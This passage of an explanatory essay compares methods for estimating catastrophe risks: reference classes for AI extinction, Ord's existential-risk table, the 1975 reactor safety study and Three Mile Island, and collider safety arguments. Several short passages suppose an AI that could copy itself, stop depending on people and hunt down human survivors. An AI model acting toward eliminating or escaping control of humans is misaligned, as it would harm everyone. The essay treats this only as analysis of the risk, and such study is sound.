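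The asteroid entry is lower but still seems much too high. It implies that an object over 10 km hits the Earth every 1.5 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an interval of 6 million years for objects over just 5 km, and NEOMOD 3 gives 33 million. A probability of 1 in 1.5 million per century would be much closer to other estimates, so Freitas-Groff may have entered a per-century figure as an annual one.

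For the class of species, the main evidence is the extinctions that followed humans' spread around the world. About half of all species of large animals, and 67% of the genera, died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the others caused. Averaging over all eight lowers the share of large species lost to about 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primates lowers it to 0.1%. Freitas-Groff also looked at animals that people brought to islands. Each new mammal predator raised a bird species' probability of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no effect.

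These extinctions took thousands of years, so it is unclear what they imply for the next 50. If AI caused extinctions as slowly as humans did, the probability over 50 years would be close to zero. But AI might do as much computation in 50 years as all the human brains of prehistory did, and if computation is the relevant measure, the full percentages would apply. Freitas-Groff gives each possibility some weight, and more fossil evidence would not help to choose between them.

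The class of earlier inventions depends on how one counts. After n threatening inventions that did not cause extinction, Freitas-Groff's method gives the next one a probability of

1 / (2n + 2).

Grouping the inventions into nine categories gives an estimate of 5%, but counting about 80 of them separately gives 0.6%. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. If all probabilities were considered equally credible at the start, nine harmless categories would give 9%. Nine cases are also too few to rule out a probability of 40% at the 1% level, because all nine would still be harmless about 1% of the time.

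Existing AI systems have killed too few people for anyone to fit a reliable curve, though they may seem the most natural reference class. titotal expects that such a curve would give a very low probability of extinction, but objects that it would describe current AI, not the future systems people fear.

Across the classes, Freitas-Groff's starting estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Their average depends heavily on the method, since the ordinary average is 3.75% but the geometric mean, which gives more weight to the low numbers, is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

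Critics of this kind of forecasting call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing a reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. This is useful because two people who disagree about whether the risk is 0.01% or 10% may get no further by comparing numbers, but they can discuss whether AI is relevantly like humans arriving in Australia. On Hájek's view, they would be stating what their probabilities are conditional on.

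### Comparing AI with the causes of past catastrophes

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* starts with events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics, which gives a rate of about 2% per year. Events that killed at least 10% are about ten times rarer, at 0.2% per year, which implies about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. The records show suspicious jumps in the 1500s and 1900s, probably because reporting improved.

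In this range, the rate is inversely proportional to the share of people killed. Steinhardt does not extend the pattern to the death of everyone, but doing so would give a rate of 0.02% per year, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the survival formula gives humans a probability of e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion, of lasting 200,000 years. So if the pattern held throughout prehistory, it must break down well before it reaches extinction. But survival in the Stone Age is not evidence against a pattern that began recently, as it might have if modern weapons made the largest wars deadlier.

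Steinhardt disagrees with people who argue that technology has changed the world too much for historical rates to mean anything. No technology has directly caused a catastrophe of this size so far, so Steinhardt argues that a technology's novelty alone cannot justify a much higher estimate. The estimate should depend on whether the technology resembles things that did cause catastrophes, such as organisms that multiply and that their victims are not adapted to, or organized groups of people seeking land or power. Steinhardt thinks AI resembles both, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate in very large groups. Steinhardt therefore adds 10 percentage points to the 5% probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. The resemblance is a reason to go above the historical rate, but it does not determine how far above.

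The comparison with extinct species is more useful when it includes the reasons extinction is usually rare. Steinhardt explains that prey species evolve defences against their predators, and a predator that eats too much of its prey begins to starve. Humans escaped this limit because they could live on many other foods while hunting one species to extinction. Similarly, an AI system would have a strong reason to keep people alive if it needed them to run its power stations, but not if it could run the stations itself. Researchers can investigate that kind of dependence directly, without first deciding how many ape species to include in an average.

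### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the probability of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years from both natural and human-made risks. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and other outcomes.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
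| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose aims conflict with those of humans | 1 in 10 |

The asteroid estimate has the most data behind it, but it also includes a judgement about how likely an impact is to permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ord puts the chance of an impact by an object over 1 km this century at 1 in 120,000. If other objects add little to the risk, an existential risk of 1 in a million implies a probability of about 12% that such an impact would ruin those prospects.

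For nuclear war and climate change, researchers have physical models of part of the process. They can simulate how smoke from burning cities would darken the sky, although ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that teams disagree about how much smoke there would be. They still have to use judgement to estimate whether humanity would ever recover. The estimates for AI and engineered pandemics rest almost entirely on judgement, and so must the estimate for unforeseen risks, since nobody knows what those risks are. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's total of 1 in 6, most of which comes from AI.

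Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls this surprisingly precise for such a subject, and suggests that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain for some risks. The essay also says it is unclear whether the AI estimate covers only systems that try to seize control, or also those that make catastrophic mistakes or obey a malicious owner.

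When uncertain estimates are ranked, overestimated risks also tend to rise to the top. Suppose ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high, correct, or ten times too low. There is a 98% chance that at least one threat will be estimated at 1 in 1,000 and top the list. The large gap between AI and asteroids in Ord's table may be real, but the table alone is weak evidence for it because the AI estimate is much more open to error.

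### Whether to start from a low natural rate

The best argument for starting with a low probability is that human extinction is difficult, whatever the cause. Almost everyone has to die at around the same time, as Freitas-Groff points out, and people live in very different environments and can respond to a threat as it develops. The probability of extinction is the probability that a disaster happens multiplied by the probability that nobody survives it if it does. The natural record may contain evidence about survival even if it contains none about how often a new technology will cause disasters. Humans survived the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Someone who predicts extinction from a technology should explain how it would reach people even in places like these.

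Freitas-Groff also argues that forecasters should use an approach that has worked where they could observe the results. The most successful participants in forecasting tournaments usually begin with a base rate and adjust it.

The reply is that a new cause of catastrophe can also change the probability of survival. An AI system with a reason to eliminate humans might search for survivors, unlike dust from an eruption. Freitas-Groff thinks this best explains how human-made risks could be much higher than natural ones, and expects estimates based on known extinction threats to be too low for AI. People can also design a pathogen to get past defences that would stop a natural one. In such cases, the communities that survived Toba are poor evidence about who would survive.

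A new process therefore calls for a new reference class, but the new class does not have to give a higher probability. Nobody has yet observed a case of AI that surpasses humans in general, so the class has no members, and people fill the gap with comparisons that disagree. One response is to divide one's credence among them. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI belongs with the known extinction threats, at 0.005% over 50 years, and 10% confident that it belongs with the displaced species, at 6.7%. Her overall estimate is

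0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 6.7% ≈ 0.67%.

That is more than a hundred times the low figure, and nearly all of it comes from the comparison she considers less likely to be right. She can only keep an estimate near 0.005% if she is almost certain the alarming comparison is wrong. But the same arithmetic would make any invention look dangerous if someone proposed a frightening enough comparison and she gave it 10% without a good reason. The 10% therefore needs its own justification, such as evidence that AI systems would no longer depend on people.

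## Testing estimates built on a theory of the technology: reactors and particle colliders

People who estimate the danger from AI have no agreed account of how a catastrophe would happen, so they rely on comparisons with extinct species and defective products. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, know which pumps and valves have to fail before a reactor melts down, and physicists can work out much of what happens when two protons hit each other in a collider. Both groups have used this knowledge to calculate the probability of disasters that had never happened. We can now compare part of the reactor calculation with real accidents.

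### How engineers calculated the probability of a meltdown

The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive fragments in it go on decaying. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. American officials wanted to show that this was very unlikely, but *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes how their early attempts went badly. Some experts refused to give a probability for a 1957 report because they thought a number would encourage the belief that anyone could calculate one. In the mid-1960s a contractor offered estimates from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million billion per year, which officials found too optimistic and too uncertain to use.

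In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead a new attempt. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Sixty people worked over three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

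Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Here is a simplified example with invented figures. A cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and a single valve that all the water must pass through. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and the valve sticks 1 time in 1,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. The system fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, so its probability of failure is about

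1/10,000 + 1/1,000 ≈ 1/900.

Multiplying by the probability of a broken pipe gives about one meltdown in 900,000 reactor-years from this cause. Engineers can do this calculation without having seen a meltdown, because pumps and valves fail often enough to measure their failure rates. They can also use it to decide what to fix. The valve contributes ten times as much to the risk as the two pumps, so adding a third pump would hardly help.

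The team examined thousands of such paths and added up the probabilities of those that led to a melted core. The total was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors the team expected the United States to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melted core each year.

### The comparison with meteorites

The team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody outside the plant. To estimate the deaths from worse ones, it combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. It estimated the probability of an accident killing 1,000 people or more at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year, or 1 in a million per year for 100 reactors. In the study's executive summary, the team noted that the probability for 100 reactors was the same as that of a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American population centre, and plotted the two risks on the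 same chart.

This comparison used impacts as a benchmark, and it made reactors look extremely safe. The summary put an individual's risk of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. It gave the uncertainty in the reactor probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

The chart included only deaths soon after an accident. Elsewhere, the summary gave an estimate of about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, for an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year. A meteorite has no comparable delayed effect, so leaving out the cancers made the reactors look safer by comparison.

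### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to examine the study. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were in general "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). They thought a factor of five was too small but did not have time to work out a better one.

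Their clearest example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how often three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the three fail independently, all of them fail 1 time in a trillion. If instead 1% of single failures are cases in which every rod fails, the answer is 1 in a million. The team had no good reason to prefer any particular value in between, so it multiplied the two extremes and took the square root:

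√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or 1 in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The choice of average therefore changed the result by far more than the stated factor of five, and no measurement supported that choice. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They could check the study's figure for the whole shutdown system against some data. During a test, operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found its shutdown system inoperable, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. At that rate, if a failure goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the system will be out of order about 6 times in every 100,000 that operators need it. That is four to five times the study's estimate. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the estimate for one of the study's more important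 components was wrong by about the whole stated margin of error.

The reviewers also objected that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without increasing the uncertainty to allow for differences between them. Some of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shut-off that made one type of meltdown ten times less likely in one of the reactors the team had studied.

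### Failures with a common cause

The calculation for the two pumps assumed that they fail independently. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, both pumps fail about 1 time in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and a third pump maintained by the same crew would add little protection.

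In March 1975, a few months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed that a single cause can disable systems that are supposed to back one another up. The fire affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. At the worst point, operators had lost control of all eleven valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, and their only source of extra water was a small pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time.

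The main study had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 probability of causing a meltdown. Part of the calculation concerned the last four valves, which failed after five and a half hours. The team treated that as the average time to failure in a random process with a constant failure rate, which gives a probability of 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%, that the valves would fail sooner. But the valves had failed because they ran out of compressed air, as Lewis and colleagues point out, so the model did not describe how they failed. By the team's reasoning, Lewis and colleagues add, a car that has just travelled 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next one.

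Human error is another common cause, and it is hard to put into a diagram of pumps and valves. An operator may disable a safety system while trying to help, or save the plant by improvising, as the operators did at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the study had overlooked some serious mistakes and given operators too little credit for rescues, but they could not tell which error was larger.

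Nobody could prove that the list of accidents was complete, either. Some reviewers had "a nagging uncertainty" that an important one would turn up. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the probability of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

### Three Mile Island and the record since

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The commission told Congress, in a statement sent by its chairman (Hendrie, 1979), that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method wherever the data were good enough.

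Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The normal cooling pumps failed, and the backup pumps did not deliver water. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, while the controls showed that it had closed. The operators did not realize that the reactor was losing water, so they turned off the emergency cooling. The containment building held, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

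The month before, Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, had counted about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. The probability of at least one meltdown in that time was 2% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 10% at 1 in 4,000, the upper end of the study's range. The accident was therefore unlikely on the study's figures, but one event this unlikely does not refute them.

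The staff of the commission that investigated the accident judged the study more generously. *Technical Staff Analysis Reports Summary* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) says the study's best estimates implied a 13% chance of "an accident" by then, and its upper bounds implied 80%. But 13% in 400 reactor-years is a rate of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, seven times the study's rate for a melted core, so the staff presumably counted less severe accidents too.

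We have much more experience now. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was of a Soviet design that the study did not cover, so we leave it out below. The world has never had 500 commercial reactors operating at once, so the total since the start of 1979 is less than 24,000 reactor-years. The United States has run roughly 100 reactors for most of that time, or about 5,000 reactor-years.

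| Record | Meltdowns expected at 1 in 20,000 | What happened | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, about 5,000 reactor-years | 0.25 | 1 melted core | 22% |
| World, at most 24,000 reactor-years, counting accidents | 1.2 | 2 accidents | 34% |
| World, at most 24,000 reactor-years, counting cores | 1.2 | 4 melted cores | 3% |

The world figures overstate the number of reactor-years, which favors the study. The last two rows differ because one tsunami disabled three reactors. The 3% is calculated as if every core melted independently, but these three did not. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis, fires and earthquakes among the common causes of multiple failures.

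The estimate of 1 in 20,000 has therefore held up fairly well, although the true rate may have been several times higher. The test is imperfect because the estimate was calculated for the reactors of 1975, and the industry made its plants and procedures safer after 1979, partly because of the study and partly because of the accident at Three Mile Island.

We can learn almost nothing from this record about the figures in the chart with the meteorites. No reactor accident has killed 1,000 people soon after it happened. At the study's rate of 1 in 100 million, we would expect 0.00024 such accidents in 24,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, we would expect 0.24, and there would still be a 79% chance of seeing none. We can use operating experience to test the probability of a meltdown, but we would need far more of it to test the probability of the worst meltdowns.

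### The case for the method

Defenders of the study disputed how bad its numbers were. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) cites a report by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, which found that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So even these defenders accepted the reviewers' main criticism. Later experience also counts against the claim about the average. If the meltdown rate were 12 times lower than 1 in 20,000, there would be less than a 1 in 200 chance of two or more accidents in 24,000 reactor-years.

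A better defence is that the study found real weaknesses. Before 1975, designers concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island was an accident of this kind, and the investigating commission's staff concluded that people should have expected something like it. The team also found a weak point at the Surry plant in Virginia, one of the two it examined, and a change in inspections then made one of the main accident paths there 20 times less likely.

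The study did not foresee the exact sequence at Three Mile Island. Bartel notes that the analysis of Surry included no case in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps they needed. Its warning that small leaks deserved more attention would still have been useful if regulators had acted on it. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the commission's research priorities did not adequately reflect this finding.

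A comparison between two parts of a plant can be reliable even when the total is not. Suppose the engineers in the example with the pumps and the valve forgot about earthquakes. Their total would be too low, perhaps by a large factor, but the valve would still contribute ten times as much as the pumps, and replacing it would still be worthwhile. Similarly, the commission told its staff in 1979 that they could use the study's estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

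After Three Mile Island, regulators returned to the method and added studies of fires, earthquakes and operators' mistakes. A 1990 reassessment of five American plants used 15 more years of data and found them safer than the original study had. According to the short history in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, analysts by then no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest technology and could concentrate on making them safer.

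### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

A particle collider accelerates particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. Before two large colliders opened, one at Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York and one at CERN near Geneva, some people feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three ways this might happen. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision might start a bubble of a lower state that would spread at the speed of light. A collision might also create a clump of "strange matter", which contains a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks, and the clump might convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Finally, a collision might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet.

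Engineers can't build a fault tree for a collider disaster, because there are no measured failure rates to put in it. But cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, and many of these collisions are more energetic than any in a collider. If such collisions destroyed what they hit, the Moon and the stars would not still be there. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, about the decay of empty space. Robert Jaffe and colleagues later applied it to strange matter in a safety review for Brookhaven. They used the Moon because it has no atmosphere to shield its surface.

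The record of natural extinctions provides little evidence about new technology because our ancestors never faced it. The cosmic-ray argument avoids this problem because collisions nearly the same as those in a collider already happen in nature. The same physical laws govern a collision whether people or an exploding star accelerated the particles. This makes the argument one of the soundest available inferences from a natural record to a technological risk. It also meets the requirement that the record and the risk come from the same process better than any of the reference classes for AI do.

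"Nearly" matters, however. In CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), two protons meet head-on with a combined energy of up to 14 trillion electronvolts. A cosmic ray usually hits a particle that is almost at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. To match the LHC, a proton from space needs an energy of

E ≈ (14 × 10¹²)² / (2 × 0.94 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁷ electronvolts,

about 15,000 times the energy of a single proton in the LHC. Cosmic rays reach this energy, so the collisions do occur. But whatever they create flies off at almost the speed of light and might pass straight through the Moon, while something created in a head-on collision could be slow enough to stay in the Earth.

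Physicists therefore looked for places where the products would also slow down naturally. Arnon Dar and colleagues considered cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. If these collisions produced dangerous clumps of strange matter, the galaxy's magnetic fields would slow the clumps, and new stars would absorb them as they formed. The clumps would then make the stars explode, so the observed number of exploding stars limits how often such collisions can produce them. From this limit, Dar and colleagues calculated that the probability of the Brookhaven collider producing a dangerous clump was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

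Ord and colleagues describe several arguments about black holes that Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined in 2008. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, and astronomers can see that the stars have survived far longer than they could have if cosmic rays were making dangerous black holes.

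### Objections to the collider estimates

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that a very small upper limit on the probability of disaster may still allow too much risk. A limit of 2 in a billion per year becomes 2 in 100 million over ten years of operation. With about 6 billion people alive at the time, that allows an expected loss of 120 lives, not counting future generations. Kent argued that ordinary standards for radiation hazards would require a much lower limit. Even if the limit is correct, physicists cannot show that an experiment is acceptable just by pointing out that the number is small. Kent also found mistakes in the probabilities stated in different versions of the safety papers.

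In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the reasoning ignored survivorship bias, since observers only live on planets that collisions have not destroyed. The same problem can affect estimates of natural extinction rates. The bias is most serious for the decay of empty space, because the resulting bubble would expand at the speed of light and give no warning. It is less serious for black holes, because our existence does not depend on the survival of distant white dwarfs.

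Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the bias by considering when the Earth formed. If natural collisions destroyed planets often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later ones would be unlikely to last long enough for intelligent life to develop. But the Earth formed fairly late for a planet of its kind. From this and the earlier Brookhaven analysis, they calculated a risk from colliders of less than 1 in a trillion per year. That is lower than the earlier limit, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a greater risk. Ord and colleagues point out, however, that the Brookhaven collider had already been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

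The argument about black holes also changed, as Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A 2003 CERN report relied on the theory that black holes evaporate, and a pioneer of that theory questioned it the following year. CERN commissioned further work, which led to the 2008 paper.

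Johnson suggests that this history might be a sign of research aimed at a fixed conclusion. It could also be ordinary scientific progress, in which researchers replace weak arguments with better ones. Either way, several arguments presented with confidence turned out to be inadequate within ten years, and any estimate of how likely the latest one is to contain a mistake should take that into account.

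### The probability that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this concern into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that calculates the probability of X takes its own argument for granted, so what it really provides is P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. A reader wants P(X). The argument is either sound or not, and adding the two possibilities gives

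P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. She also thinks that, even if it does, the probability of a catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

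A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and most flawed papers are never retracted. In 2007 one of the LHC's own magnet units exploded in a test because the designers had overlooked what the director of the laboratory that built it called a "very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews had missed the mistake, Johnson reports.

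To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model derived from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C). For an asteroid, the theory is gravity, and the model is a description of the asteroid's position, its speed and the bodies that pull on it. Then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

If these are 99.99%, 99.9% and 99.9%, the argument has about a 1 in 500 chance of containing a flaw. Small chances of error add up in a long argument. The argument about strange matter and exploding stars needed around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the argument was supposed to establish.

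Castle Bravo, a nuclear test in 1954, shows how a model can fail even when the theory is sound. The designers were leading experts, and the danger of the experiment gave them every reason to get the number right. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

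### What to assume if the argument fails

The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what it should be for the LHC. The table varies only P(X | not A), with the reported risk fixed at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
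|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A flaw in a safety argument does not show that the technology is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected one such argument, the risk was still tiny. Someone who thinks that black holes would almost certainly be harmless even if every published safety argument failed can therefore accept the formula and keep a very low estimate. But she needs grounds for that confidence other than the report, and she should be able to explain them. The formula shows that the report's figure of one in a billion is not enough on its own, but it does not establish that one in a million is the right answer.

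Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept an average loss of at most 1,000 lives from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), must be below 0.15%. They could find no argument for a number that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this hardly helps to choose between estimates of one in a billion and one in a million, because that outcome was almost certain under either estimate.

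One objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove with certainty that this is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. Another objection is that extra uncertainty could lower the probability as easily as raise it. That is true when the reported probability is 50%, but when it is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher.

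This also explains why a possible flaw in the argument matters much less for asteroids. The long-run probability of an impact by an object over 1 km is 1 in 6,400 per century. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind this figure is flawed, and the true probability would then be ten times higher, the overall probability rises only to about 1 in 5,900. Astronomers have also checked the impact rate against lunar craters, but nobody can check an estimate of one in a billion against a record of disasters.

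The best remedy is to have more than one argument. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, all three will be flawed only 1 time in a million. The black-hole paper is strong because it has an independent argument from white dwarfs, which does not need the theory that black holes evaporate. But arguments, like pumps, can fail from a common cause. If one flaw in ten comes from an assumption that all three arguments share, all three will be flawed at least 1 time in 1,000.

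Experts who work closely together are more likely to share such an assumption. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group came from the laboratory's own theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings was expecting a visiting position there. These ties do not make the argument about white dwarfs wrong, and other physicists can check it. Ord and colleagues recommend having a second team argue that the experiment is dangerous, with the two teams repeatedly criticizing each other's work. Finding that second team for the LHC would have been difficult, because by CERN's own count half of the world's particle physicists went there for their research.

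## Judging estimates of human extinction from AI

Critics of the collider estimates could explain what was wrong with a particular step in a written argument. People who estimate the probability of human extinction from AI seldom publish an argument that others can check in this way, and their estimates differ enormously. titotal shows a survey in which AI experts put the probability of human extinction within five years at between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10.

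Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They accept a probability for asteroid impacts but not for extinction from AI, so their argument depends on a difference between the two risks.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust her judgement. Their example of deduction comes from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he assumes that everything else about the man is predictable.

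In their view, astronomers can combine past cases with theory because an impact is a purely physical event. An AI forecaster has no comparable cases or theory. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. One method of predicting when AI will match humans assumes that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is shaky and the method does not address loss of control. The forecaster can only rely on judgement, and they think that judgement still requires past cases or a theory, even if the forecaster doesn't have to explain them.

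Narayanan and Kapoor's account of asteroids is only partly right. Astronomers have found nearly all the large near-Earth asteroids and can count them, so the impact rate is more secure than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest when they describe astronomers as extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones. They are too confident, however, about the probability of a catastrophe. They write that data from nuclear tests and a few physical assumptions are enough to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The usual estimate of that threshold spans a factor of 100 in energy, and the number of deaths would also depend on trade, food stores and governments.

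Estimates of the risks from asteroids and AI both depend on judgement, so "purely physical" overstates the difference between them. For asteroids, though, measurements limit how far judgement can raise the estimate. If only an object of at least about 1 km could kill a quarter of humanity, the long-run probability of an impact doing so is at most 1 in 6,400 per century, however badly people would cope with famine. Nobody has measured anything that sets a similar limit on the probability of extinction from AI.

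The claim that AI has no useful past cases is roughly right too. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave starting estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and forecasters can only use judgement to choose among them. The claim about theory has more exceptions. Reactor engineers had no complete theory of accidents either, but they could break an accident into steps and measure how often each step failed. Forecasters can also break an AI catastrophe into steps, but they have to guess most of the probabilities.

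titotal illustrates the danger with a forecast from 2015, when the election analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Trump won the nomination. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the connections between stages, since whatever gets a candidate through one stage may help at the next. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage but 90% at each later one, his overall chance would have been about 30%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake, and a sceptic can make the result as low as they like by adding more steps.

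### What experts and forecasters estimate

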